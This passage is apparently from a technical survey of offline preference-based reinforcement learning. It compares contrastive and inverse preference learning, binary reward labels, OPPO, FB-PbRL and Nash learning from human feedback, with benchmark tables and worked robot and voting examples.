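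Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method beat implicit Q-learning on a learned reward in five of the six tasks. The labels came from an expert model's estimate of regret, which matched the method's assumption that preferences reflect regret. With camera images as input, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for implicit Q-learning.

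More recent work applies the idea to language models and to learning safe policies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) puts regret into a loss similar to that of direct preference optimization, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a KL version of the contrastive loss.

### Inverse preference learning

Another way to avoid a separate reward model is to read the reward off $Q$. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, rearrange the Bellman equation:

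$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Suppose the cup robot is two steps from finishing. If $Q$ is 0.99 for the next step and the state after it is worth 1, the implied reward is $0.99-0.99\times1=0$. If $Q$ is 1 for the final step and nothing follows, the implied reward is 1. The method adds up the implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry loss, and adjusts $Q$ until the totals fit the comparisons. Between these updates to $Q$, it updates $V$ on the whole unlabelled log, as implicit Q-learning does. It finishes with the same weighted cloning.

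Adding the same constant to every reward does not change comparisons between equally long clips, so $Q$ could grow without bound. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise large implied rewards. Without the penalty, the score on the medium-replay hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4. The penalty determines the constant by keeping rewards near zero, which may not match what the person wants in tasks that end early. Otherwise, the method assumes, as an ordinary reward model does, that people compare clips by their partial return.

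### Binary reward labelling

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) runs an ordinary offline algorithm on rewards assigned directly from the comparisons, without training a reward model. Every step of the preferred clip gets +1, and every step of the other clip gets −1.

These crude labels fit the preference data best when rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears twice. Raising any reward in a winning clip or lowering any reward in a losing clip makes the recorded choice more probable, so the best fit gives every step in a winning clip a reward of 1 and every step in a losing clip a reward of −1. This holds for any model in which a higher total reward makes a clip more likely to win, including Bradley-Terry. If a step appears in several clips, its average label depends on how often those clips won, and therefore on which clips they were compared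 with.

Xu and colleagues tested the labels on the nine hopper, walker and half-cheetah logs, using scripted comparisons of 20-step clips. The averages here come from their totals:

| Labels or method | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 85.0 |
| Binary labels | 65.2 |
| Learned reward model | 56.2 |
| Inverse preference learning | 39.0 |

On the three medium-expert logs, training with binary labels worked about as well as training with the true reward. On the medium-replay logs, binary labels led to scores of 28.5 for the hopper and 34.9 for the walker, compared with 94.1 and 75.4 with the true reward. Good labels mattered most on these varied logs, as in the tests with deliberately wrong rewards.

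Xu and colleagues suggest that binary labels keep more of the information in the comparisons than a reward model does. In a separate test, their labels for preferred and rejected clips differed by 1.6 to 1.9, while a reward model's differed by 0.3 to 0.4. But a gap four or five times as large also weakens an algorithm's pessimism, so part of the binary labels' advantage may come from their scale.

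### Imitating the preferred kind of trajectory

Decision Transformer imitates trajectories with a requested return. *Offline preference-guided policy optimization*, or OPPO, replaces that number with a vector. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, train three things together:

1. An encoder turns each recorded trajectory into a vector $z$.
2. A policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from its vector.
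3. A single vector $z^*$ learns to lie closer to the winners than to the losers:

$$\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert-\lVert z^*-z^-\rVert+m,\ 0\big)$$

The margin $m$ is how much closer $z^*$ must be to the winner than to the loser for the loss to be zero. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero if $z^*$ is 2 away from the winner and 5 away from the loser. If the distances are 4 and 4.5, the loss is 0.5. The comparisons also train the encoder to separate trajectories that people judge differently. After training, the robot acts with $z=z^*$. The assumption is that people prefer whichever trajectory is more like an ideal one.

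With 50,000 scripted comparisons, OPPO scored a total of 717.7 on the nine logs, against 714.5 for Decision Transformer with the true reward and 683.0 with a learned one. When Kang and colleagues gave the same policy the vector of the worst trajectory in each log instead of $z^*$, it totalled 448.9, so the policy could reach well over half of OPPO's score without knowing the preferences. Using fewer labels lowered the score most on the medium-replay hopper log, from 88.9 to 68.5 with 500 comparisons.

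### Results on the same human labels

Several of these methods have results on the four hopper and walker logs that Kim and colleagues labelled for Preference Transformer, with 100 or 500 human comparisons per log:

| Method | Walker, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, implicit Q-learning | 107.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
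| Ordinary reward model | 109.1 | 68.8 | 103.0 | 70.2 | 87.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Inverse preference learning | 108.5 | 59.9 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 79.1 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| OPPO | 106.4 | 74.9 | 107.8 | 93.1 | 95.6 |

The figures come from three papers that used different code, so small differences mean little. Training on the true reward scored low on one hopper log, but that score has a standard deviation of 41.5, which explains how other methods could beat it. Of the three direct methods, only OPPO scores higher on average than training on learned rewards.

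Contrastive preference learning did worst on the medium-replay walker log. Hejna and colleagues point out that one person labelled that log by following a rule planned in advance, which may not resemble regret. They also had too few comparisons to train the policy directly, so they first trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would choose, then used it to label many more pairs. That model doesn't assign rewards to steps, but it is still a learned approximation of the person's preferences and can be wrong.

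### Learning many policies first and choosing between them

FB-PbRL, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), uses a log without rewards to learn where actions lead before it uses any comparisons. It relies on the *successor measure*, which is how often a policy is expected to visit each state-action pair after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each pair's value in this measure by its reward and adding up the results gives $Q$, so the same successor measure can be combined with any reward.

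Storing a separate measure for every policy would be impossible. Two neural networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate it for a whole family of policies, each named by a vector $z$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Training on the unlabelled log thus produces many policies before anyone has said what the robot should do. With reward labels, a formula would give the right $z$. With comparisons, the method looks for the $z$ that best explains them:

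$$L(z)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(z^\top B(\sigma^+)-z^\top B(\sigma^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B$ over a segment. Suppose $B$ had only two components, one for holding the cup level and one for being near the table, and the winning clip averaged (0.9, 0.5) and the losing one (0.2, 0.6). With $z=(1,0)$, the predicted chance of that judgement is 67%. With $z=(0,1)$, it is 48%, so the search moves towards level carrying. A real $z$ has up to a few hundred components, which is still far fewer than the parameters of a typical reward network.

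This method also has an implicit reward, which the derivation assumes is a weighted sum of the components of $B$. Under a further condition on $B$, the vector $z$ is the list of weights. In a second stage, the method adjusts $F$ and $B$ along with $z$ to suit the task.

Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL as their main benchmark because of the survival instinct. They used 16 tasks in which simulated bodies run, walk, jump or reach a corner, with logs from an agent that explored without any reward. Each task had 2,000 scripted comparisons. The figures below average four tasks per column, each scored out of 1,000:

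| Method | Learned reward? | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | no | 202 | 242 | 309 | 16 |
| OPPO | no | 251 | 247 | 569 | 24 |
| OPRL | yes | 276 | 254 | 631 | 337 |
| CLARIFY | yes | 272 | 249 | 603 | 318 |
| LiRE | yes | 313 | 232 | 379 | 102 |
| FB-PbRL, search for $z$ only | no | 424 | 533 | 663 | 69 |
| FB-PbRL, full | no | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |

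On the quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. The method also did well with human labels on a button-pressing task and on one of two pen-turning logs, but on the other pen-turning log it scored 70.2, below DPPO's 76.3.

Much of the method's lead seems to come from the representations it learned before it was trained on the comparisons. When Yang and colleagues kept those representations but used an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to guide the second stage, the scores were 537, 601 and 714 on the first three groups of tasks. These scores are lower than the full method's but well above those of every older method.

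They also compared FB-PbRL with methods that choose $z$ from 10,000 steps labelled with the true reward. FB-PbRL was given comparisons drawn from the same number of steps. It averaged 826 on the quadruped tasks, where the best of the other methods averaged 619, and was slightly ahead on the cheetah. It scored lower on the walker (699 against 720) and the point mass (501 against 671). The methods with true rewards did not adjust their networks to each task, so the quadruped result doesn't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

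### Where learned rewards do better

Two older direct methods in the table, DPPO and OPPO, also lost. DPPO, a 2023 method by An and colleagues, trains the policy to favour preferred segments. Both methods scored under 25 on the point mass tasks, while OPRL scored 337. OPRL and CLARIFY had the advantage of choosing their own questions. LiRE is a fairer comparison because it learns a reward without choosing questions that way, though its ranked lists carry more information than separate pairs. LiRE beat OPPO on the cheetah and the point mass but lost to it on the walker and the quadruped.

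A likely reason for the point mass result is that OPPO imitates whole trajectories and has few good ones to copy, since an aimless explorer rarely goes straight to a corner and stays there. Decision Transformer had the same weakness in the Ant Maze tasks.

Theory doesn't favour either approach in general. Jia and colleagues prove nearly identical bounds on the data needed for an explicit reward model and for direct preference optimization. The bound for the direct method also assumes a deterministic environment.

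### Actions missing from the comparisons

Suppose the owner has compared only the careful slide with a tilted carry, and the slide wins 80% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, contrastive preference learning makes the slide four times as likely as the tilted carry. Both of these policies do that:

| Policy | Slide | Tilted carry | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Reckless | 8% | 2% | 90% |

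Their losses are identical. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, because its loss compares probabilities only for responses in the data. Its derivation includes a KL penalty, but the loss doesn't measure how much probability the policy has moved to the throw. That amount depends on how the network generalises.

A separate reward model has no more information about throws, but the offline algorithm that uses it has its own pessimism, which penalizes the throw. A direct loss needs another way to penalize it. Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing clip's total by a number $\lambda$ below 1, so the loss falls when the policy gives more probability to both recorded clips. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss when the slide wins is 0.46 for the careful policy and 1.02 for the reckless one. They also start from a cloned policy, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

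For language models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing responses generated by the reference policy. If the comparisons come from elsewhere, they first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, with returns between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, none of the policies they consider makes any trajectory more than about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

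Inverse preference learning and binary labels get their pessimism from the algorithm they are combined with. FB-PbRL uses its own policy's next action in its training target, so it could overestimate the value of unrecorded actions, though this is less likely when the log contains a lot of exploration. FB-PbRL also can't make up for poor coverage in the log. On the point mass task with its goal in the bottom right corner, it scored 6 out of 1,000, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to poor coverage of that area. Even methods given the true rewards scored at most 236.

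### Which methods still contain a score

| Method | What replaces the reward | What people are assumed to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | hidden scores of whole responses |
| Identity preference optimization | average win rate | nothing specific |
| Contrastive preference learning | $\alpha\log\pi$ | regret |
| Inverse preference learning | $Q-\gamma V$ | total reward in a clip |
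| Binary reward labelling | +1 or −1 | total reward in a clip |
| OPPO | distance from $z^*$ | similarity to an ideal trajectory |
| FB-PbRL | $z^\top B$ | average reward in a clip |

Each of these methods ranks options by a single number, so none can represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. This includes OPPO, which Kang and colleagues present as a way around the limits of a scalar reward. OPPO fits the comparisons using one distance per trajectory, and ranking by distance can't produce a cycle. It doesn't require a trajectory's score to be a sum over steps, though, so it could in principle learn that the robot should use each arm once.

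### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the score. It trains a model that takes two options and predicts how often people prefer the first. It then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every possible rival:

$$\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

Rafailov and colleagues call this a *von Neumann winner*. With a finite set of options, one always exists if the policy may choose at random. In practice, the method also penalizes moving away from a reference policy, but the example below leaves out this penalty.

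For Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose votes form an even cycle, the Nash policy picks each delivery a third of the time. Uneven win rates are more revealing. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Delivery | Average win rate | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2/3 |

If every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A first because of its big win over B. A robot that always chose A would lose to C 60% of the time. The Nash policy mostly chooses C. Against a rival that always picks A, it wins

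$$\tfrac16\times0.5+\tfrac16\times0.1+\tfrac23\times0.6=0.5$$

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C. No fixed rival can do better than a tie.

When one option beats all the others, the Nash policy always chooses it. In the simulation with five people, it would pick B, which the majority preferred, whereas training on a learned reward picked R. In a true cycle, the Nash policy randomises, but whatever Ana, Ben and Chloe's robot does on a given morning, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative.

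Missing comparisons are also a bigger problem without a score. If nobody had compared A with C, a Bradley-Terry model would infer from the other two results that A beats C 93% of the time. A general preference model has no rule for inferring the missing result, and a small change in its estimate can change the policy substantially. The Nash policy chooses C two thirds of the time if the estimate is that C beats A 60% of the time, but always chooses A if the estimate is that A beats C 60% of the time.
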